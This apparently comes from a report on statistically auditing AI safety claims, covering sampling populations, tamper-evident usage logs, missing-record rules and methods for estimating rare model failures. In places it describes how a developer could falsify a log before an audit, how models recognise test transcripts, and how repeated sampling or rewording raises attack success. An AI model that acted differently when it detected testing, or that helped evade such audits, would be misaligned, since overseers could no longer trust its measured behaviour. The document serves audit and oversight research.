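| Kind of claim | Least access that could verify it | What the auditor would still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails on fewer than 1% of a stated set of prompts | Answers only, with the prompts and grading rules | The developer doesn't give the auditor special answers |
| A safeguard triggers in fewer than 5% of real sessions | A random sample from the usage log | The log is complete and unaltered |
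| The developer ran and graded its tests as described | Test logs and documents, with enough model access to rerun a sample | The developer disclosed all the relevant tests |
| The auditor tested the same model that ordinary users get | Deployment records or signed evidence from the hardware | The records or hardware are trustworthy |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability, even without safeguards | A version without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it | No better method would bring out the ability |
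| The model has no hidden objective | Probably weights and training data, which may still not be enough | Current methods would find the objective if it existed |
| The company followed its own safety policy | Documents, internal logs and staff interviews | The records are complete and the staff are candid |

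## Which conversations the sample should be drawn from

A failure rate is meaningful only for a specified set of requests. An election has one list of ballots, but an auditor of an AI model could sample from a published test set, new prompts that the auditor writes, or real users' conversations with the model. The same model can fail at very different rates on each.

Suppose a model fails on 20% of the prompts that testers design to make it fail and on 0.05% of ordinary ones. Its failure rate on any mixture of these prompts is the weighted average of the two rates.

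| Population | Share of difficult prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published test set | 100% | 20% |
| Auditor's fresh prompts | 10% | 2.0% |
| Real usage | 0.1% | 0.07% |

A claim that this model fails on fewer than 1% of requests is true of real usage and false of the other two populations.

A model's failure rate on a test set can differ widely from its rate in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates for OpenAI's models both on ordinary ChatGPT traffic and on "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had previously drawn out bad answers. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 21.0% of its answers to the test set, about 330 times its rate of 63.4 per 100,000 answers in ordinary traffic. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the model never failed on the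 test set but failed 11.4 times per 100,000 answers in traffic, so no fixed factor converts one rate into the other.

Failure rates on a test set can even move in the opposite direction from rates in traffic. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the test set but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in traffic. Across three model updates, rates in traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the test set predicted the direction in only seven of them.

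Test sets are practical because the list of prompts is fixed and anyone who has it can repeat the test. But a developer can train its model on published prompts or recognize them when they arrive. Fresh prompts avoid this problem, although the measured rate then depends on which prompts the auditor writes, so a second auditor with a different mix would get a different rate from the same model. An auditor can define the population by publishing the procedure for writing prompts, such as a program that builds them from a list of topics, and stating that the result applies to all the prompts the program can produce.

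To check a claim about what happens to users, an auditor needs to sample real conversations. These also contain few of the cues that lead a model to classify a conversation as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests.

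A claim about real usage must also state the period it covers. In the same data, the failure rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks. A sample from March may therefore be poor evidence about June. When a claim is published on launch day, there is no usage of the new model to sample yet. Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's failure rates by having it write the next answer in real conversations with an older model. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate observed later, but one was 21 times too low. An auditor would have to check a launch-day claim again once people had used the model.

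### Requests, conversations or users

The choice of unit (requests, conversations or users) matters as much as the choice of population. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations of ten requests, and the model gives 100 bad answers among the 100,000. Those bad answers could go to 100 different users, or they could fill ten conversations belonging to five users.

| Unit counted | Failures spread out | Failures concentrated |
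|---|---|---|
| Requests with a bad answer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Conversations with at least one | 1% | 0.1% |
| Users with at least one | 10% | 0.5% |

A developer that wants to report a low rate will count messages rather than users. In OpenAI's estimates of sensitive conversations, the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania was seven times the share of messages that did, and for emotional reliance it was five times.

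The auditor must sample the same unit that the claim is about. If the claim is about requests, the auditor can draw single requests, or draw whole conversations and give each one a single score. Reading all ten answers in each of 100 conversations does not give 1,000 independent observations, because failures cluster within a conversation. A user who has talked a model into misbehaving once will often get it to misbehave again. If the sequential test treated those answers as independent, its risk limit would no longer hold.

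### Usage logs as stored ballots

An AI company's usage log is its closest equivalent to the ballots in an election audit. An auditor can fix the number of conversations in it by choosing a past period, such as March. The developer can't prepare special answers for the audit, because the answers went to real users before anyone knew which ones an auditor would read.

The developer can still alter the log, because the log is on its own computers. A four-step protocol could limit this. Its parts come from published designs, but combining them to audit a chatbot's failure rate is this report's own proposal.

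1. **The developer commits to the log.** Every day, it computes a hash of each conversation, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the record. It combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash of 32 bytes is left, and publishes that one.
2. **Public randomness picks the records.** The auditor and the developer generate record numbers by a method that neither controls, and only after the developer has published the hash.
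3. **The developer produces those records.** With each one it supplies the neighboring hashes that connect the record to the published hash. For a log of a million conversations, that takes 20 hashes per record.
4. **Users check that the log includes their conversations.** The developer gives any user who asks the same kind of proof.

The order of the first two steps comes from *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking language models that run on many operators' computers. It chooses the positions to audit with a random function whose output anyone can verify, and runs that function only after the operators have posted their commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a similar spot check for large computing jobs, in which a verifier re-runs random parts of a declared job and compares the results with securely logged values.

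Two parties who distrust each other can produce random numbers with a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a secret number and commits to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and a fixed formula combines them. If either number was random, so is the result. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use this protocol for a different purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

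#### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment prevents changes to the log after the hash is published, but the developer could edit the log before then. Suppose a million conversations include 20,000 failures, a rate of 2%. The developer could run its own classifier over each day's conversations, delete 18,000 of the failures, and commit to the rest. The failure rate in the log would be about 0.2%, and the sequential test would confirm a 1% claim.

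The fourth step is meant to catch this. If one affected user in 1,000 checked, about 18 people would find their conversations missing, and the chance that nobody noticed would be negligible. However, a person who got help with a crime has good reason not to check. If only one affected user in 100,000 checked, the chance that anyone noticed would be just 16%. A user who noticed would also need proof. Without it, they would be no better off than the voters who noticed misprinted ballots.

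*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) solves both problems for a simpler kind of AI. It audits classifiers, such as programs that approve loans, for fairness. The customer's software and the company's server sign each query and answer, so either side can later prove what the other sent. The customer's software then sends the auditor a hash of the exchange. This gives the auditor a list of every exchange without revealing what was in them, and the company can't remove any from it. In the paper's tests, this added at most about a quarter of a second to each query.

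During the audit, the company must show that randomly chosen records match the customers' hashes. If the audit checks 7,600 records, a company that misstated its fairness gap by one percentage point would have about a five-in-a-billion chance of going undetected.

The method would be even more useful for failure rates, where canaries worked poorly. To make a 2% failure rate look like 0.2%, a developer has to remove or rewrite about 1.8% of its records. If the auditor holds a hash from every user, a sample of 373 records has a 99.9% chance of including at least one that was removed or rewritten. In the earlier example, 20 canaries caught the developer only 31% of the time. Here each sampled record acts as a canary, and the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what an honest answer would be.

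Franzese and colleagues assume that the company doesn't create fake customers. A dishonest developer could dilute its failures with harmless invented conversations. To lower a 2% failure rate across a million real conversations to 0.2%, it would have to add nine million fakes, which even a rough independent count should expose. The harder problem for chatbots is that the developer usually writes the app, so its own software would produce the hashes. Independent hashes would have to come from other companies' apps, browser extensions or large business customers.

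### Records the developer can't produce

When a sampled record is missing, the auditor can't draw another in its place, because a developer would then have a reason to lose the records that look bad. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, introduced the rule that Stark's later method uses for missing ballots. A "phantom" is a listed ballot that nobody can find, and the rule replaces it with an "evil zombie", an imaginary ballot that counts as much as possible against the reported result. They prove that the risk limit still holds. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting at remote locations, uses the same rule for ballots delayed or lost in the mail.

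The rule also covers ballots missing from the manifest, as long as officials know an upper bound on the total. Suppose a manifest lists 22,371 ballots and officials are sure that people cast no more than 24,000. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000. If they draw a number above 22,371, the manifest has no ballot for it, so they count it against the winner. The auditors don't need to know how many ballots are missing, and they penalize the winner only for the missing ones they draw.

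Under a worst-case assumption, an audit of a failure rate counts each missing conversation as a failure. If the auditor requests 1,000 conversations and the developer can't produce ten of them, the sample's failure rate is 1% even if the other 990 answers are perfect, so the sample can't confirm a claim of under 1%. In the sequential test with a guess of 0.2%, T would be about 0.0003, and the developer would need roughly 1,380 more clean records in a row to reach the required 20. A sample of 1,000 can confirm the claim only if at most three records are missing or bad.

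The developer may have lost the ten records innocently, and applying the rule doesn't imply otherwise. But the rule makes poor record-keeping count against the developer, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

### Where the upper bound could come from

Without an upper bound on the number of conversations, a developer could delete some and renumber the rest, and the auditor would never request a missing one. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could work in that situation. Election officials can get an upper bound on the number of ballots by counting the signatures in pollbooks, which voters sign on arrival, or fall back on the number of registered voters, a much looser bound.

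To test a claim of a low failure rate, auditors need an upper bound on the number of conversations that is very close to the number logged. Election auditors can tolerate a few percent of phantoms if the winner is ten points ahead. But in an audit of a model, if the log lists 980,000 conversations and the bound is one million, 2% of draws will find no record. Those draws count as failures, so the audit can't confirm a failure rate below 1%. Even with a gap of 0.5%, a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would appear to fail on 0.7% of requests, and the average audit would grow from 620 records to about 5,900.

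The possible sources of such a bound for AI models are based on reasoning and have not been tested in practice. Billing records are the most obvious source. Business customers pay for each token and keep their own invoices, and a developer that hides paid conversations has to explain where the revenue came from. But free products generate no invoices, and flat monthly subscriptions don't show how many conversations took place.

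A small gap in token totals can also mean that many conversations are missing, because conversations differ in length. Suppose a million conversations average 2,000 tokens, and the log accounts for all but 0.5% of the tokens billed. If the missing conversations averaged 100 tokens, there would be about 100,000 of them. The auditor could avoid this problem by drawing tokens at random and reading the answers that contain them, but this would give a failure rate per token, which few people would find meaningful.

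Cankaya and colleagues propose a source that doesn't depend on the developer's accounts. Devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the auditor, who could later demand the data behind any of them. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random demands would have a 96% chance of exposing it. The devices are meant to verify international agreements on AI, and nobody has built one yet. An auditor using them to count conversations would also have to work out which pieces of traffic belonged together.

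### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, along with temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They say their rates best describe the remaining traffic. Those exclusions suit a research study but would leave large gaps in an audit of everything the company sells.

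If the missing-record rule applies to conversations that the developer never kept, a developer cannot support a 1% claim when those conversations make up more than 1% of its traffic. Election law provides no easy precedent for an exemption. Colorado withholds some machine-read vote records to protect voters' anonymity, and Stark's election-audit method still counts those records against the reported winner.

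The developer could limit its claim to the conversations it keeps. This is honest if the developer states the limit, but readers would learn little about the other conversations. If 30% of conversations are not logged, a behavior could occur in less than 1% of logged conversations and still occur in almost 31% of all conversations. A business customer that keeps its own records could also draw and grade a random sample without showing the conversations to anyone else.

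Users also delete conversations, so the longer an auditor waits, the more records will be missing. Drawing a few records every day, soon after each commitment, would reduce this loss.

### Reading private conversations

People may have written about an illness, a divorce or a crime in the conversations the auditor draws. The auditor often has to read everything that came before an answer to judge it.

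Asking each user for permission doesn't solve the problem. If 5% refuse and the auditor counts their records as missing, the claim fails. If the auditor skips those records, the sample covers only users who are willing to share, and they may use the model differently than those who refuse.

In an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million conversations, Williams and colleagues used records from which software had removed account details and identifying information. Models graded the conversations, and the published results contain only overall rates and comparisons. This limits what staff and readers learn about any one user, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account of the whole process. An auditor could ask to run their own grading program on the developer's servers and receive only the grades, though they would need some assurance that the developer had run the program unchanged on the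 right records.

Franzese and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove that a record matches a customer's hash without revealing the record. But someone or something still has to read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it is a failure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would issue verifiable "receipts" for the data they process, and suggests that an AI agent might one day examine these receipts on the verifier's behalf and report only its main conclusion.

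#### Public conversations as a substitute

An outsider can avoid private data by using conversations that people agreed to publish. WildChat contains a million such conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who received free access to ChatGPT models in return. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, regenerated the final answers with newer OpenAI models, and compared the new answers' failure rates with those in real traffic.

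On average, the WildChat rates were within about a factor of three of the rates in real traffic, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the claim. If a model fails on 0.5% of WildChat prompts, a threefold error in either direction would put its rate in real traffic anywhere from 0.17% to 1.5%, so the result can't settle a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time. A WildChat rate of 0.01% would be good evidence for that claim, because even a real rate 11 times higher would be only about 0.1%.

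As a substitute, WildChat works worst for tasks in which the model uses tools or works through many steps. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with such tasks than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. WildChat is also public, so a dishonest developer could recognize its prompts.

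### How the three views read the log

Sampling from a usage log instead of test prompts doesn't change the arithmetic of sequential sampling, and a few hundred records may still be enough to settle a claim about a 1% rate. But the audit loses some independence, because outsiders need the developer's help to read a usage log, whereas they can write test prompts themselves.

Sampling from finished conversations is more useful to people who worry that developers are dishonest. A developer can then cheat only by tampering with the list of conversations, and auditors have better tools against that than against answers tailored to an audit. Most of those tools need hashes from users or an independent count of conversations, and chatbot companies don't routinely supply either to auditors.

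Supporters of inside access argue that using a company's logs is already a form of inside access, and that somebody also has to examine how its servers write records and which products bypass the logging. This view seems right for claims about real usage, but the auditor needs less access than its supporters usually ask for. The logging system and a random sample of records are enough, without the model's weights.

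### Sampling by stratum

An auditor can divide a log into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. The groups might be based on product, language, or whether an automatic filter has flagged the conversation as risky. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the auditor draws more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then corrects for the uneven sampling.

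Suppose a filter flags 10,000 conversations in a log of a million. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include about ten flagged conversations. A stratified sample could take 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, with each flagged one representing 20 conversations in the log and each unflagged one representing 1,980. Each failure in the flagged group would add 0.002 percentage points to the estimated overall rate, and each failure in the unflagged group would add about 0.2 points.

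The result is valid even if the filter is inaccurate or designed to mislead, because the auditor draws at random within each group. A poor filter only makes the audit less efficient. The failures it misses end up in the large unflagged group, where each one the auditor finds counts 99 times as much as one in the flagged group.

Stratified sampling complicates the test because the same overall failure rate can arise in many ways. If flagged conversations made up 10% of a log, an overall rate of 1% could mean that 10% of them failed and nothing else did, or that none of them failed and 1.1% of the others did. The auditor has to rule out every such combination. Spertus and Stark (2022), in *Sweeter than SUITE*, do this by keeping a running measure of the evidence for each stratum, multiplying the measures together, and using the combination of failure rates that gives the weakest evidence. When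 they reanalyzed a 2018 audit of 40 ballots in Kalamazoo, Michigan, this method reduced the measured risk from 3.7% to 0.3% with no extra ballots.

Auditors can also use the results so far to decide which stratum to sample next, as long as the choice doesn't depend on records they haven't yet seen. In Spertus and Stark's simulations, audits that stopped sampling a stratum once it was unlikely to yield more evidence always needed fewer ballots on average than audits that kept sampling every stratum in proportion to its size.

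Auditors can use different methods for different strata. Election officials compare ballots with machine records where the equipment allows it and use a ballot-polling audit elsewhere. An AI auditor could likewise regrade conversations from the developer's consumer app and compare the results with the developer's stored grades, where those exist. For the API, the auditor could read a fresh sample of conversations supplied by the customers who kept them.

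## Whether sampling can detect rare failures

A few hundred answers can be enough to check a claim about a 1% failure rate, but many safety claims concern much rarer events. A claim that a model helps someone build a weapon in fewer than 1% of conversations would reassure few people. For very low rates, the number of answers an auditor needs becomes the main obstacle.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n random answers contain no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. An auditor who finds no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p only if this chance is at most 5%. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the auditor needs about 3/p answers without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

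Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks. A test with no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, supports a failure rate below about 0.57%. For software in general, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure.

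The costs below assume that each answer costs one cent and takes a person one minute to grade. Both are round numbers for illustration.

| Claimed limit | Clean answers needed | Cost of the answers | Time to grade them by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $3 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | 25 years of full-time work |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | 25,000 years of full-time work |

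An auditor could afford to generate enough answers to test a claim that a model fails only once in a million answers, but probably could not afford to have people grade them. Another model could grade them cheaply, but if it wrongly flagged even a tiny share of the good answers, the false alarms would outnumber the real failures.

These figures are also minimums, because they are enough only if the auditor sees no failures. If the true rate is half the claimed limit, a sample of 3/p answers will contain no failures only about 22% of the time. The sequential test needs slightly more answers. If the auditor guesses that the true rate is one-fifth of the limit, confirming a one-in-a-million claim takes about 3.7 million answers without a failure.

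Rare failures matter because so many people use these models. OpenAI alone reports more than a billion weekly users. If each of them sent ten requests a week, a model that failed once in a million requests would fail about 10,000 times a week. An auditor who drew 3,000 of those requests at random would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures.

Even developers face this limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the forecasting method of Williams and colleagues can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

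### Drawing likely failures more often

In importance sampling, the auditor draws likely failures more often than they occur and corrects for this by giving each one less weight, as in uneven sampling from strata.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is about drug doses, and the model fails on 1% of those and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so an auditor drawing at random would need 100,000 requests on average to see one failure. The auditor could instead draw half the sample from dose requests and weight each one by dose requests' share of real requests divided by their share of the sample, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A sample of 2,000 would then contain about ten failures. With exactly ten, the estimated failure rate would be 10 × 0.002/2,000, or one in 100,000.

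The estimate is accurate but much weaker as a guarantee. The sample contains only 1,000 requests about other subjects. Even if the model passed on all of them, by the rule of three its failure rate on those subjects could still be as high as 0.3%, 300 times the estimated overall rate. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes strengthen the guarantee by proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and sampling only the rest. If the rest make up one input in 1,000, the engineers need only a thousandth as many runs. Auditors can't do this for a large language model because they have no such proof.

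Importance sampling works best when failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school math problems, using templates that each had about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. In one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers test a small sample, identify which names and numbers appear in the failures, draw those more often in the next round, and repeat this several times.

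In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer model runs. In another case the reduction was less than fourfold. The method needs no access to the model beyond its answers, so an outsider could use it. But it requires a set of prompts with a known structure, and it can't estimate where failures are until it has found some. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to detect with their budget, which are the cases an auditor would most want help with.

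#### Sampling from an unsafe copy

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and a harmful answer may appear only once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer by sampling from an unsafe copy of the model. They make the copy by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They then weight each sampled answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

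On five models with up to about 14 billion parameters, the estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But an auditor needs the model's weights to make the copy, and each estimate covers only one prompt.

The copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the copy rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original produces, most samples miss those failures and the few that include one give it an enormous weight, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. A reader of the LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* raised a similar problem with a related method. If the altered model says "numbskull" more often but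 not "buffoon", the auditor will underestimate how often the original insults people.

#### Climbing toward severe failures

An auditor can also break a rare event into several more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten long answers is very long, and one in ten very long answers is extremely long. A prompt then has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an extremely long answer, which the auditor can calculate without estimating any probability below one in ten.

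Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach with black-box access in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produced the most severe behavior and make small random changes to them to find more. They estimated the probability of excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries for an estimate.

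Length is convenient because it shows how close a prompt came to causing a failure. For many safety failures, the answers themselves provide no such measure. A flat refusal, for example, doesn't show how close the model came to complying. Eshra and colleagues also used artificial prompts, generated from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

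### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An auditor who sees no failures may still be able to tell which prompts came closest to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. They then use the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

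The forecast assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a pattern. If one prompt in n has an elicitation probability above p, then −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n multiply it by 0.75 twice, giving 3.89, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should produce the behavior about 2% of the time.

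Jones and colleagues tested whether small samples can forecast rare failures, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error across those sizes was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some errors must have been very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires many samples per prompt.

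The method assumes that the small sample and the later requests come from the same distribution, and that the pattern continues beyond the prompts the auditor has tested. Either assumption may be false. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that none of the first 900 used, testing those 900 doesn't show how well the trick works.

Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful prompts to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. The set also consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so a random split would usually put versions of the same request in both groups.

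Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used a sample of real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability, across a larger set of such prompts, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, so it consistently understated the risk. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the sample.

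Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining models to make the forecasts more accurate. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. A developer could retrain a model this way before release, but an outside auditor has to assess the model as it is. For now, a forecast of frequent failures seems a good reason to investigate, but a reassuring forecast has no risk limit and shouldn't be used to confirm a claim.

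### Estimating from the model's internals

Importance sampling can't produce a useful estimate if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without finding such an input.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on very small models, with one to four layers. They chose outputs that occurred once in every 100,000 to one billion inputs, and established the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

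One method splits the model's final activations into two parts and assumes that they vary independently, so the auditor can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. About 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to include some very rare outputs. The estimate will be too low if, in real runs, values of the first part that favor a dangerous output tend to occur with values of the second part that also favor it.

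The internal methods did better than ordinary random sampling but worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task with a method that moves up through several levels of a score, much as Eshra and colleagues do with the length of answers. It also introduces a way to evaluate estimates that accounts for the different consequences of guessing too low and too high.

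Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply internal signals to safety tasks on larger models. As the model writes several answers, they use its activations to predict which unfinished answers are most likely to end in a failure, and devote more of the sampling to continuing those. All the text comes from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe copy. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling, but an auditor would need access to the activations.

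### Searching for weak spots

Auditors often care more about whether a serious weakness exists than about its exact probability. In that case, they can search for it directly and change the search as they learn. Zhou and colleagues worked out what auditors can prove with such a search.

They define a failure mode as a subgroup of requests that is large enough to matter, such as 5% of the total, and on which the model's average score is below a chosen threshold. They then test two opposing hypotheses:

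- **The model's hypothesis** is that no such subgroup exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found a weakness.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's search strategy will find such a subgroup within a fixed budget. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious subgroup, draws a random request from it and bets that the model will get it wrong. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in the subgroup is 50%. In the simplest version of the test, a wrong answer multiplies the running number by 0.50/0.15, or 3.3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. Three wrong answers in a row would take it past 20, enough to reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that every large subgroup meets the threshold. The auditor may switch subgroups at any time, because if that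 hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can be expected to increase the number.

The test of the auditor's hypothesis starts only after the search budget runs out, and this time right answers increase the running number. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier would be useless, because the strategy might still find a weakness.

#### What passing means

Unless the auditor searches well, passing the audit doesn't show that the model is robust. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, provided that the search strategy is certain to eventually settle on a weak subgroup if one exists. With a worse strategy, a model can pass because the auditor looked in the wrong places.

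In a first experiment, researchers used 448 difficult science questions to simulate a model that was weak in chemistry. The model answered at least 85% of biology and physics questions correctly, but only 25% to 40% of chemistry questions in the most severe version. An auditor who sampled evenly across known subgroups often passed the faulty models, as did one who trained a predictor of weak spots on 30 questions beforehand and never updated it. An adaptive auditor, who retrained the predictor after every answer, detected the weakness much more often. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 answers to detect it.

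The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned which categories were worst and concentrated on them. A third experiment, with a bird-recognition model and simulated errors, gave similar results.

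The paper's claim that an audit can reach a rigorous conclusion from about 20 observations therefore applies to finding a weakness when the auditor has a good idea of where to look. Clearing a model takes longer, and in these experiments the test for passing didn't begin until the auditor had made 40 observations.

The weaknesses were also fairly common. If a subgroup contains 5% of requests and the model fails on more than 15% of those, the overall failure rate is above 0.75%. An auditor could set a much smaller minimum size for subgroups, but would then have far more of them to search.

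#### How much a failed search is worth

Kaur gives a method for calculating how much an unsuccessful search should reassure people. Suppose a search would find harmful behavior in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. If the search would also find harmful behavior in 90% of acceptable models, finding nothing would provide no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

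These percentages are made up. Auditors rarely know the real ones, but experiments with planted behaviors can give rough estimates. In AuditBench, the best set of tools found the hidden behavior in 58% of investigations. If a search with that detection rate never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would divide the odds that a behavior was present by only about 2.4.

### Average rates and determined attackers

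A targeted search can't verify an average rate by itself, because the auditor chooses unusual requests. In the clinical experiment, someone who looked only at the worst category would have measured 58% agreement, when the average was 88%. Importance sampling can correct for this because the auditor knows how much more often each request appears in the sample than in real use. People who try one trick after another usually don't know this, so they can't make the correction. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of prompt.

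Verifying a model's average failure rate reveals little about what a determined attacker can get from it. A model that passes an audit may still fail whenever someone types a particular phrase. If that phrase spreads from one request in 100,000 to one in 100, the failure rate rises to at least 1% without any change to the model.

Attackers can also repeat a prompt until they get a harmful answer. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing one, then by the rule of three, someone who sends the prompt 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 313 harmful requests without special tricks. The model complied with 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

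Rewording a question can help an attacker even more. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, another model in the study, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a third model reword the question 25 times, with no attempt to trick Phi-4. The most effective version had a 19% chance of getting a harmful answer.

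A claim about resistance to attack therefore needs to specify the attack, including the number of attempts, the time available, and the attackers' skill and access. An auditor can still sample within those limits, for example by drawing harmful requests at random and allowing a fixed attack program 1,000 attempts at each. The results support a claim about how often that program succeeds, but a better attack might succeed more often.

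## Who decides whether an answer counts as a failure

A sampling audit counts failures, so someone has to decide which answers are failures. Lindeman and Stark note that a risk-limiting audit assumes each ballot has a correct interpretation, and election officials can mostly take this for granted. But people and machines sometimes read a ballot differently. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) reports that Colorado's audit of the 2020 presidential election produced hundreds of discrepancies, and that estimates of the discrepancy rate run as high as 0.5%.

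How well the assumption holds for an AI model depends on the kind of failure. Refusals are probably the easiest to grade, because an answer containing only an apology is plainly a refusal. Graders need a rule for partial refusals, such as the answer that withheld an injection dose but explained safer injection.

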